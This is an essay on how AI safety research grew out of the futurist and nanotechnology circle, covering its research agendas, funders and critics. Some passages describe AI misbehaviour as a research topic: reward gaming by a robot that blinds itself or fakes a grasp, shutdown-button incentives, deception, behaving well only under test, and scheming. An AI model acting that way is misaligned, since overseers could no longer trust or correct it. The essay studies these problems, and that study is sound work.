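Designing proteins also falls far short of running the kind of factory Drexler proposed. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* separates his proposal from existing work such as folding DNA into shapes, which cannot produce large objects to order. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote that manufacturing of Drexler's kind did not exist and might not be feasible, and it still did not exist by December 2026.

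Drexler has continued to work on the design problem. *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024) describes the launch of an open-source program, written partly by people with game design experience, that he hopes will lead to better designs for atomically precise manufacturing. He now calls the field "generative nanotechnology". The program may help engineers find out which machines are worth building, but they still lack the tools to build them.

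This gap is smaller in biology, because cells can already manufacture what a designer specifies. Progress in AI-assisted molecular design therefore supports the scenarios of 2025, in which an AI uses a biological weapon, more than the older ones with diamond-like machines. AI tools for designing viruses are less advanced than those for proteins, and biologists disagree about how far the virus tools will get.

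## New research agendas and new money, 2012 to 2026

A takeover scenario may convince people that AI is dangerous without giving them anything to work on. After selling the Singularity Summit in December 2012, the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concentrated on mathematical problems. But within a few years, most new AI safety research consisted of experiments in machine learning, in which programmers train a system on examples or rewards instead of writing out its rules. Researchers could run these experiments without believing in assemblers, cryonics, or even an intelligence explosion.

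### The mathematics of a self-improving agent

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent (a system that acts to achieve goals) that would reliably pursue whatever goals its builders gave it, how to specify good goals, and how to make an agent help its programmers correct their mistakes.

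A self-improving AI stays safe only if each version passes its goals on to the next. Yudkowsky had already discussed this in *Creating Friendly AI*, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, turned it into a problem in logic. They imagined an agent that builds a successor only after proving that the successor will serve its goals. If every agent approves one like itself, the goals repeat down the line like tiles on a floor. The difficulty is as follows:

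1. The first agent reasons in a formal system *T*, and so does its successor.
2. The first agent cannot check everything the successor will do, because the successor is smarter. It therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, which means proving in *T* that, for every statement *P*, if *T* proves *P* then *P* is true.
3. Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* also proves *P* itself.
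4. If *T* could prove the general claim, it could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but each generation can then prove less than the last. Practical AI systems do not require proofs before acting, so the problem may look artificial. Soares and Fallenstein replied that engineers use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that similar obstacles had appeared in some early models of reasoning with probabilities. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents*, one participant conceded that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that this work would bring anyone closer to Friendly AI, but thought a precisely stated problem was worth having. The work has continued on a small scale. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched conditions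 under which agents that weigh probabilities, instead of proving theorems, keep their properties over time.

The agenda also covered decision theory, because an AI might have to deal with copies of itself. Suppose two identical programs are accused of a crime. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves two. If only one confesses, it goes free and the other serves three. Standard causal reasoning treats the other program's choice as fixed, so confessing always saves a year. But identical programs make identical choices, so both serve either one year or two, and silence is better. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general theory that gets this right, even when the copy uses a different programming language or matches the original only 98% of the time. One of the most promising approaches they knew of came from Wei Dai, who had once written to the Extropians' list.

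Soares and Fallenstein argued that understanding what people mean does not make a machine care about it. Humans know that sex evolved for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. They wanted an AI to learn values from examples and to ask its operators about anything the examples left unclear. Without asking, an AI that had only seen pictures of happy people labelled "good" might fill the world with smiling mechanical dolls.

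Yudkowsky had proposed a more ambitious goal, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. Roughly, the AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Soares and Fallenstein discussed a similar idea from Bostrom but thought it still belonged mostly to philosophy. They suggested that researchers start with the more limited problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button. The agent will try to get the button pressed if it expects to do better by its own goals after shutting down, and will try to prevent this if it expects to do worse.

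Soares and Fallenstein gave four reasons for choosing these problems. People could make progress on them without knowing how advanced AI would work, and few others were trying. The results would help with safety in particular, although Soares and Fallenstein admitted that the work might also make AI more capable. Researchers also could not safely leave such problems to AI, since a machine with a reason to deceive people should not design its own safeguards.

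MIRI compared its aim to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal program that searches a tree of every possible move. No computer can finish that search, but the idea explains what practical chess programs approximate. MIRI wanted a similar account of general intelligence before anyone built it. The weakness of the comparison is that nobody knew whether a theory of ideal agents would apply to the systems engineers eventually built.

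The longevity and nanotechnology circle had fairly little influence on the agenda. It cites Good on the intelligence explosion and names a topic after Vinge, but it does not cite Drexler. None of its problems depends on assemblers or on curing ageing. Soares and Fallenstein do use an example in which a machine is judged by how much diamond it leaves in the world. Diamond was the nanotechnologists' favourite material, but it is also easy to define by its atomic structure. The agenda did keep Yudkowsky's picture, from the 1990s, of a single agent that might become too powerful for anyone to correct.

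### Experiments on learning systems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) started from the machines that researchers already had. It defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour and used an office cleaning robot to explain five kinds of problem. The robot might knock over a vase in its way, or switch off its own vision so that it cannot see any mess. It might throw away someone's phone because its owners do not have time to answer questions about every object. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

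A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the world. If the penalty depends on how far the room is from its original state, the robot will also try to stop people from changing anything. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

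Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents without imagining superintelligence, and that imagining it could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They listed MIRI and Oxford's FHI under the heading "Futurist Community" and noted that neither had done much work on modern machine learning. A month later, in *New paper* (2016), MIRI described the disagreement as one about where to begin. MIRI's older agenda began with the long-term problems that people understood least, while Amodei and colleagues began with those most relevant to existing systems. MIRI also announced that it would spend about half its time on a second agenda, in case advanced AI arrived fairly soon and resembled current machine learning. *New paper* matched topics across the three agendas, sometimes very roughly.

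| MIRI, 2014 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | MIRI's second agenda, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Making an AI want to have little impact | Avoiding side effects | Measuring impact |
| Realistic models of the world | Stopping a system from gaming its reward | Goals about the world, not about sensor readings |
| Spotting gaps in the training examples | Coping with unfamiliar situations | Spotting gaps in the training examples |
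| | Oversight when human attention is scarce | Helping overseers judge a system's actions |
| | Safe experimentation | |
| Decision theory, uncertainty about logic, reasoning about smarter successors | | |

The last row contains most of the work on self-improving agents, which neither of the newer agendas continued. Several other problems survived in testable form. Some of the same people were also involved. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had helped refine the tiling research at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. On side effects, the paper cited an informal discussion by Stuart Armstrong of FHI. It also thanked Shane Legg, Toby Ord and MIRI's Jessica Taylor for comments or discussions. The older community therefore contributed some of the questions, although the methods came mostly from machine learning.

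In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others published a way to train a system without writing down its goal. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to assign each clip a score *r* that explains these choices, using the rule

P(A preferred to B) = e^(*r*ₐ) / (e^(*r*ₐ) + e^(*r*ᵦ)).

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, for instance, the program predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. The system then practises to raise its score. With about 900 such choices, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Another simulated robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, which made a safety technique an ordinary part of building commercial AI.

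Training on human feedback is much easier than extrapolating human values, because it uses what people prefer now. But it also reproduces people's mistakes, as in the robot hand example. People find it harder to notice mistakes in work they do not understand.

By 2026 researchers were giving some alignment work to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten measurable failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. These methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting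 the agents with ideas from human researchers did not improve the results.

This is close to what Soares and Fallenstein had warned against, because they thought nobody could safely delegate alignment research to a highly intelligent AI that had reasons to deceive people. Chen and colleagues do not refute that warning, because they chose failures that public tests already measure, so people could check the agents' results. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test might still pass. But the study shows that researchers can reduce some kinds of bad behaviour without first having a theory of ideal agents.

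### The lesson of molecular nanotechnology

Experiments on current systems also made AI safety more acceptable to other scientists. Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director until 2015, examined what can happen to a field without that acceptance in his 2017 case studies for Open Philanthropy. He chose the cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk research, where he expected Open Philanthropy to apply the lessons first.

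Muehlhauser's cautionary examples were cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, whose advocates had sought publicity before doing much technical work and had alienated scientists in neighbouring fields. He adds that those scientists resented seeing unproven ideas get more attention than their own research, and that some wrongly assumed the attention had brought in a lot of money. One cryonicist, whose account Muehlhauser treats with caution, says cryobiologists even threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

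Drexler's career partly fits the pattern. He published *Engines of Creation* six years before he made the technical case in *Nanosystems*. Smalley first attacked his ideas in *Scientific American* in 2001, arguing that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around a reaction and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules without them. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their final exchange on 1 December 2003. Smalley ended it by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," a complaint about the fear of runaway replicators.

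Two days later, President George W. Bush signed a law that gave the US nanotechnology programme, begun under Bill Clinton, a firmer legal basis. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's subject, but the final law called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which many chemists already worked on. Muehlhauser writes that the programme largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Its supporters also had a political reason to exclude him, because the public debate that Bill Joy started in 2000 had linked Drexler's assemblers with the end of the world.

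Muehlhauser himself stresses that the quarrel may not have made much difference. By the time of the 2003 exchange, Drexler had had seventeen years to win chemists over, and nobody had built an assembler.

It is also hard to show that the case studies changed what funders did. *Concrete Problems* had appeared a year earlier and thanked Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and his colleagues Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research, which it had asked outside experts to review. A year later it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's papers on uncertainty about logic. Open Philanthropy was therefore already relying on the judgement of scientists in neighbouring fields, and Muehlhauser's history gave it another reason to continue.

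Muehlhauser found a more encouraging example in bioethics. He estimated that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and he thought this money probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. Bioethicists succeeded partly because American doctors had neglected the subject. AI researchers had mostly neglected the long-term risks of AI, which left a similar opening. AI safety also had an advantage over nanotechnology because its researchers could experiment on working machines.

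### Drexler without the single agent

Drexler himself came to reject the picture at the centre of MIRI's early agenda. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report he published at FHI in 2019, he proposed that advanced AI would arrive as Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do particular jobs:

1. AI research consists of tasks such as writing code, choosing data and testing models.
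2. As AI systems get better at these tasks, they speed up the development of new AI systems.
3. Eventually there are services that outperform people at every task, including the task of developing new services.
4. None of them has to be an agent with long-term goals of its own. Each can have a limited job, budget and deadline.

On this account, AI still improves AI, as Good had predicted, but the improvement happens across an industry and doesn't require any single machine to rewrite itself. People could have one system check another's work and compare the answers of several. Drexler had made a related distinction in 1986, when he expected technical AI to change the world through engineering whether or not any machine thought like a person. He still saw dangers in a world of AI services, because people could use them for war or repression, and someone could choose to build a dangerous agent.

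Critics replied that people will want agents, because a system that can run a project for months without supervision is more useful than one that waits for the next instruction. Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would favour builders who left out restrictive rules, and the same pressure works against limits on a service's job or budget. A single model trained on many tasks might also outperform a chain of specialised ones.

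Developments since 2019 partly support each side. Chen and colleagues used automated researchers to improve other AI systems on a limited task, much as Drexler expected. But companies now sell general-purpose models, which look less like the collection of specialised services he described.

In his more recent essays, including "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", Drexler argues that people expect a superintelligence to want to survive because every intelligence they have met evolved, and evolution removes creatures that do not protect themselves. Yudkowsky made a similar point about human motives in *Creating Friendly AI*. But he and his colleagues at MIRI think that almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to keep running and gather resources, even if it did not evolve. Drexler thinks developers can get most of what they want from systems without such goals. He has written much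 less about what to do when somebody wants an agent anyway, or about how a few companies with very large models might concentrate economic power.

Peterson, Drexler's co-founder at Foresight, took a similar position. She and her colleagues described civilisation as an existing superintelligence, made of people and machines, with no single goal. They thought society would do better to strengthen voluntary cooperation than to replace it with a designed set of values, which probably nobody would agree to adopt. They considered securing ordinary computers the most pressing task, because an AI loose on the internet could exploit any weakness it found. Although Foresight had been founded thirty years earlier mainly to prepare for nanotechnology, they wrote that its most advanced form was decades away and that all the other risks they discussed were more urgent.

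### Larger donors with different interests

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, changed the scale of funding more than anyone else. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It looked into the risks of molecular manufacturing in 2015 but chose AI as a major focus. Its 2017 grant to MIRI was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the Singularity Institute's yearly expenses in 2011. By 2023 it had spent more than $300 million on AI risk. The grants in its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* include $37,000 to SecureBio for better tests of AI models and $1,610,178 to SeedAI.

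The new money came with new personal connections. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to OpenAI, where Amodei and Christiano were working while they advised Open Philanthropy. As with the older donors, these ties show who could get a funder's attention, but they do not prove who chose the research.

Jaan Tallinn is a closer link to the earlier period. He had read Yudkowsky's essays and supported the Singularity Institute before he helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. Elon Musk backed FLI's research programme with $10 million, and a grant from FLI supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*. Tallinn later gave mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which several advisers recommend grants. His donations paid for about $51 million of grants in 2024.

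Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is the donor who most resembles Peter Thiel in supporting both causes. In 2021 he gave away many of the tokens that promoters of several joke cryptocurrencies had sent him in huge numbers. FLI received tokens worth about $665 million on paper, although nobody could have sold so many at once without lowering the price. Buterin also gave MIRI about $4.4 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. He gave the Methuselah Foundation about $4 million in ether and 430 billion Dogelon Mars tokens for research on ageing. By far the largest of these three gifts went to FLI, which works on AI and other catastrophic risks, whereas Thiel had committed more to ageing than to AI risk.

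Buterin's writing is better evidence of inherited ideas than his donations are. In a 2023 essay, he argued for speeding up defensive technologies in particular and named differential development as one of the meanings of his slogan, "d/acc". This repeats Bostrom's 2002 proposal, which Drexler had anticipated with active shields.

### Foresight's AI safety grants

Foresight held workshops from 2017 to 2019 on when AGI might arrive and how rival countries and companies could cooperate over it. It then turned to computer security, in which members such as Mark Miller already had experience, and later began making grants, with yearly totals that vary by programme.

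| Programme | Total per year | Typical grant |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants, after adding a fourth category | $1.5–2 million | |
| AI safety grants, 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
| AI hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, earlier call | About $3 million | $10,000–100,000 |
| AI hubs, call closing on 31 October 2026 | | $30,000–100,000 |

The first two rows come from the Foresight Institute's *New Funding Category Open in Foresight's AI Safety Grants* and *Guidelines and Policies* (2025). Even the 2025 total is only about a tenth of what Tallinn gave in 2024. Still, Foresight has funded well-known researchers outside its old circle, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the computer scientist Dawn Song.

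Some of the grants support brain emulation, which transhumanists had wanted partly as a way to survive. The AI safety programme supports it because a copied human mind might be easier to understand and align than an artificial one. An emulated person could still be selfish or cruel, and a fast one could become very powerful, so the case for emulation depends on human faults being less dangerous than the unfamiliar faults of an artificial mind.

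Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* announced the two hubs to celebrate the organisation's 40th anniversary. The hubs offer researchers money, offices and computing power. Its earlier call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, covered longevity and molecular nanotechnology as well as AI safety, but promised those two fields smaller grants and did not require their projects to reduce AI risks.

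*AI for Science & Safety Nodes* is Foresight Institute's 2026 funding call for work on computers that communities can own, cooperation between people and AI systems, and insurance against AI risks. It also offers funding for automated nanotechnology, brain emulation and biostasis, described as "the work a good AI transition makes possible". Yudkowsky had urged the same order on the Extropians, with safe AI first and nanotechnology afterwards.

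## The dispute over what the shared culture left out, 2009 to 2026

AI safety has richer donors and newer methods than the circle that started it, but some critics think the circle's outlook still determines which harms the field takes seriously. They make two logically independent charges, that the ideas have a discreditable origin and that they leave out dangers to people alive today.

### Futurist authority

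In 2009, Dale Carrico, a teacher of aesthetic and political theory, wrote on his blog Amor Mundi that Kurzweil, Drexler, Moravec and de Grey were "not taken seriously outside the small circle" of futurists, at least for their boldest claims. He told readers to check a citation index, because high sales prove only that a book is popular.

Carrico saw superintelligence, very long lives and material abundance as wishes to escape weakness and death. He refused to debate when they would arrive and thought people should ask why they were so appealing. Anyone who cared about software security, healthcare or materials science could work on them directly, without joining what he called a "Robot Cult". His main worry was that extraordinary forecasts distorted public debate about real technology, and he accused the futurists of "anti-democratizing politics".

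Carrico's citation test was fair, and in 2009 the circle would have failed it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the AI professor David Krueger as saying that until quite recently most academics considered worries about AI alignment "very fringe". The subject has since entered ordinary computer science departments, so worries about AI would now pass the test, though claims about assemblers still would not. Carrico's psychological question also can't replace the technical one. A longing to live forever may lead someone to expect superintelligence too soon, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

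### TESCREAL and eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement, wanted to explain why companies are trying to build AGI. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that the leading figures each belonged to so many movements that listing them all made the paper unmanageable. The two therefore combined seven names into the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of a Singularity), cosmism (the hope of spreading through the universe and re-engineering it), Rationalism (the movement around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the distant future has great moral weight).

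The journal *First Monday* published their paper in 2024. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they used the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* puts their historical evidence in order:

1. In 1869 Francis Galton argued that careful marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883.
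2. Governments acted on the idea. California sterilised people it judged unfit from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a model.
3. Julian Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, wrote in 1957 that humanity could "transcend itself", and called this transhumanism.
4. From the late 1980s, the Extropians hoped to use new technology to do this within a lifetime, as a matter of personal choice.
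5. People and donors from the seven movements then founded or paid for many of the organisations that work on AGI.

Gebru says she was surprised by how direct the link was. She found it in the first book on AGI, whose co-editor, Goertzel, wanted "transhuman AGI" as a step towards beings who are no longer human. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from her institute, DAIR, concludes that the motive for building AGI is rooted in eugenics, so racism, ableism, sexism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement, which uses the language of safety to avoid accountability.

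Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. They argue that engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, so a system meant to do everything cannot be tested this way. Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it had given users authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres want companies to build systems with a defined purpose, much as Drexler proposed in 2019 for different reasons.

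In their view, people who want to rush AGI and people who fear it belong to one movement, because they share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres describes the movement as reasoning that utopia probably requires AGI, so humanity must build it as quickly as possible while keeping it under control. This describes Yudkowsky's plans around 2000 fairly well, but by 2025 he wanted a worldwide ban, which shows that a difference over probability can lead to opposite policies.

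The evidence for descent from eugenics is strongest for human enhancement. Huxley led a eugenics society and promoted transhumanism, and eugenics and transhumanism both aimed to improve human beings. But Huxley's use of the word "transhumanism" does not prove that Max More took his ideas from him. The link between eugenics and AI risk is weaker. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machine dominance came "nearer and nearer" as machines became more capable. Neither Wiener's warning nor Good's depends on a plan to improve the human race.

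The Atkinses paid for the Singularity Institute's early work, and Peter Thiel's first known support came in 2005 or 2006. Globaia says Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with more than $1.6 million from Thiel, but that is roughly what Thiel's foundation gave over many years.

The best evidence of racist attitudes comes from the Extropians' mailing list. In messages from 1996 that Torres later publicised, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and some members feared that the press would call the movement neo-Nazi. Bostrom, then a student, wrote one of the messages. In *Apology for an Old Email*, published in January 2023, he called it "disgusting", repudiated its use of a racial slur and said he had apologised within 24 hours. He said he did not support eugenics as most people understand the word, but favoured wide parental choice about genetic screening and some enhancements.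 He left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. In August 2023 an Oxford University investigation concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

These messages show what people felt able to write on the list, but they do not show that views about race influenced any argument about AI. The messages may have influenced who wanted to join the discussion, and therefore what it covered, but nobody has measured this.

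### Objections to the bundle

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine linked to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything except liberal democracy. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone in the debate as holding all seven beliefs, because an effective altruist can easily worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

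Torres worries that people who care about trillions of future lives will sacrifice people living now. Brennan replies that the disagreement is about facts. Those who fear AI mostly expect it well before 2100, so they do not need to appeal to tiny probabilities or distant generations. If they thought AI was harmless, their concern for the future would make them take climate change more seriously, perhaps enough to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes.

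This answers the claim that worry about AI requires longtermism, but Brennan goes too far in saying that philosophy hardly matters. In the earlier calculation, the reduction in risk needed to justify delaying superintelligence by a year was more than seven million times larger for someone who counts only living people than for someone who also counts future generations. Brennan also doesn't address the charge of neglect, since a person can believe that AI might kill everyone in 30 years and still think the field should do more about discrimination.

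Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, makes a related objection to another article by Torres. Vilaça argues that Torres commits the fallacy of assuming that what is true of some members of a group is true of all of them, because the article represents transhumanists with just two texts by Bostrom. Vilaça also objects to the word "eugenics" because it makes a view sound wrong before anyone has examined it. Vilaça has a personal stake, since Torres had linked "digital eugenics" to a paper Vilaça co-wrote. Vilaça says the paper only asked how some human value might survive if extinction were already unavoidable. Vilaça is also critical of alarm about AI, and thinks superintelligence may take up too much of people's "finite pool of worry" because the threat is so vivid.

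Even a completely accurate family tree of these ideas would not settle whether they are true. Galton also helped to invent correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial discrimination. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on an effective altruism forum, traces the critics' own language about utopia and apocalypse to early and mid-20th-century theology. Even if that is correct, it does not refute Gebru and Torres, just as a link to Galton does not refute Bostrom. An idea's origin can still give people a reason to check the evidence again, and it may help to explain which subjects a community never studied.

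Some transhumanists object to the acronym from the left. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticise it and discuss an alternative to what the programme calls "bourgeois futurism". They have argued elsewhere that critics ignore the progressive wing of each of the seven movements. Since at least 2007, Hughes had been writing about how governments could regulate dangerous technologies, so the circle was not uniformly libertarian.

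Computer scientists also reached the subject by their own routes. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote a paper in 2000 on working out an agent's goals from its behaviour, which later researchers used in teaching machines human values. Although he started from a technical idea that was independent of the circle, his later work is not fully so. By the time he founded a centre for safe AI in 2016, he had written about research priorities with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired.

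### A closed community

Sociologists have asked how the beliefs spread and why they last. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

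Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary student who wants to study the ethics of computing. The student joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about the future of humanity, takes a job building language models, and then reads safety research on the same forums. Each step is reasonable, but the same community has supplied the question, the reading, the career advice and most of the people who might disagree. Ahmed and colleagues also point to the money that cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation spent on these groups in 2022. The foundation closed after his exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued.

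Transformer gives more recent examples. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and a small set of donors with similar views pays for much of the training of new researchers. To join the AI Alignment Forum, writers have to gain the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

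This has drawbacks. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers compares work on "scheming" AI to the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted to find language were too ready to see it.

The insularity has practical causes too. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Academics had also kept their distance, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Cryobiologists had reacted to cryonicists in much the same way. AI safety is at least open to newcomers, since applications to one leading training programme rose about twentyfold in three years.

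### What researchers publish

If the circle's outlook had taken over AI safety research, its favourite subjects should dominate the published papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested this with a systematic review in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and with terms for stages in a system's life, from design to removal. The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear reason for making it safe, or applied only to a very narrow use. That left 383, about one in seven.

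They sorted the papers by the danger each addressed. From most to least common, the eight types were:

1. Noisy data and unusual inputs
2. Lack of monitoring, including systems nobody can interpret
3. Badly specified requirements
4. Lack of control, including goals that do not match what people want
5. Unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
6. Deliberate attacks on a system
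7. Conditions that change over time
8. Undesirable behaviour, such as a system rewriting itself or resisting correction

The last group covers the subjects closest to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's and includes a few papers about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer. They think treating existential risk as the whole field discourages people who could help and leads those who doubt the forecasts to resist safety measures, though they do not want researchers to stop studying that risk.

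The review's search for "robust" makes the field look broader by bringing in many papers about ordinary reliability. The review also mostly leaves out preprints and does not cover forums such as LessWrong, where the older community publishes much of its work, so the field looks narrower in that respect. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the recent growth. The review is good evidence that many people work on AI safety without the circle's assumptions, but it cannot show whose work most influences companies and governments.

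In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used a much narrower definition. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten major conferences from 2020 to 2025. They counted a paper as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put ordinary reliability in a separate class. On this definition, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

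Silva and Oduro start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he were all of humanity. They predicted that a field built on this idea would count threats to everyone as catastrophes and harm to Black people as mere bias. Only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers in either field that focused on race, 3 described the harm in terms of safety.

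Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions partly build in this result, because they assigned most research on social bias in language models to ethics. The number of safety papers that mention race, which they offer as an independent check, depends on the same sorting. The figure of 3 out of 254 is better evidence because the models coded each abstract's vocabulary separately. A second language model agreed with the first on most labels, and a human reader sided with the original label in 96 of the 131 cases where the two differed in the test samples.

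Their counts also include several subjects that critics say the field has neglected. A dash means the classification had no such category for that field.

| Main subject of the paper | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | – |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | – |
| Policy, regulation and standards | 21 | 140 |
| Participation and community-centred design | – | 94 |
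| Labour and data work | – | 58 |
| Several interacting AI systems | 19 | – |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | – |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | – |
| Biological risk | 1 | – |

The conference papers address the circle's own fears nearly as rarely as the critics' concerns. Only 28 safety papers cover scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or methods of controlling untrusted AI. Companies and non-profits publish much of that work elsewhere, so the true total is higher. Even so, the conference papers are not evidence that researchers ignored racism because they were working on extinction risks. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, so many researchers may prefer problems they can test on a computer.

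### Harms to people now

The early texts contained almost nothing about harm from existing AI. This omission was excusable at the time, because the texts were about machines that did not exist and few people dealt with AI in daily life. By the late 2010s, these reasons no longer justified it. Researchers had found that face analysis systems made more mistakes about some groups than others, and that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. Yet the share of safety papers mentioning any harm to people or social groups stayed close to 11% between 2020 and 2025, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

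Part of this gap can be traced to Bostrom's 2002 classification, in which no harm to a single group, not even genocide, counts as an existential risk. Tegmark reasoned similarly when an interviewer asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it would justify ignoring present harms only if work on them did nothing to prevent extinction and extinction research could use every available person and dollar. Ali, a scholar of race and information, questions the word "we" in such discussions and asks what talk of an AI apocalypse means for people outside the West.

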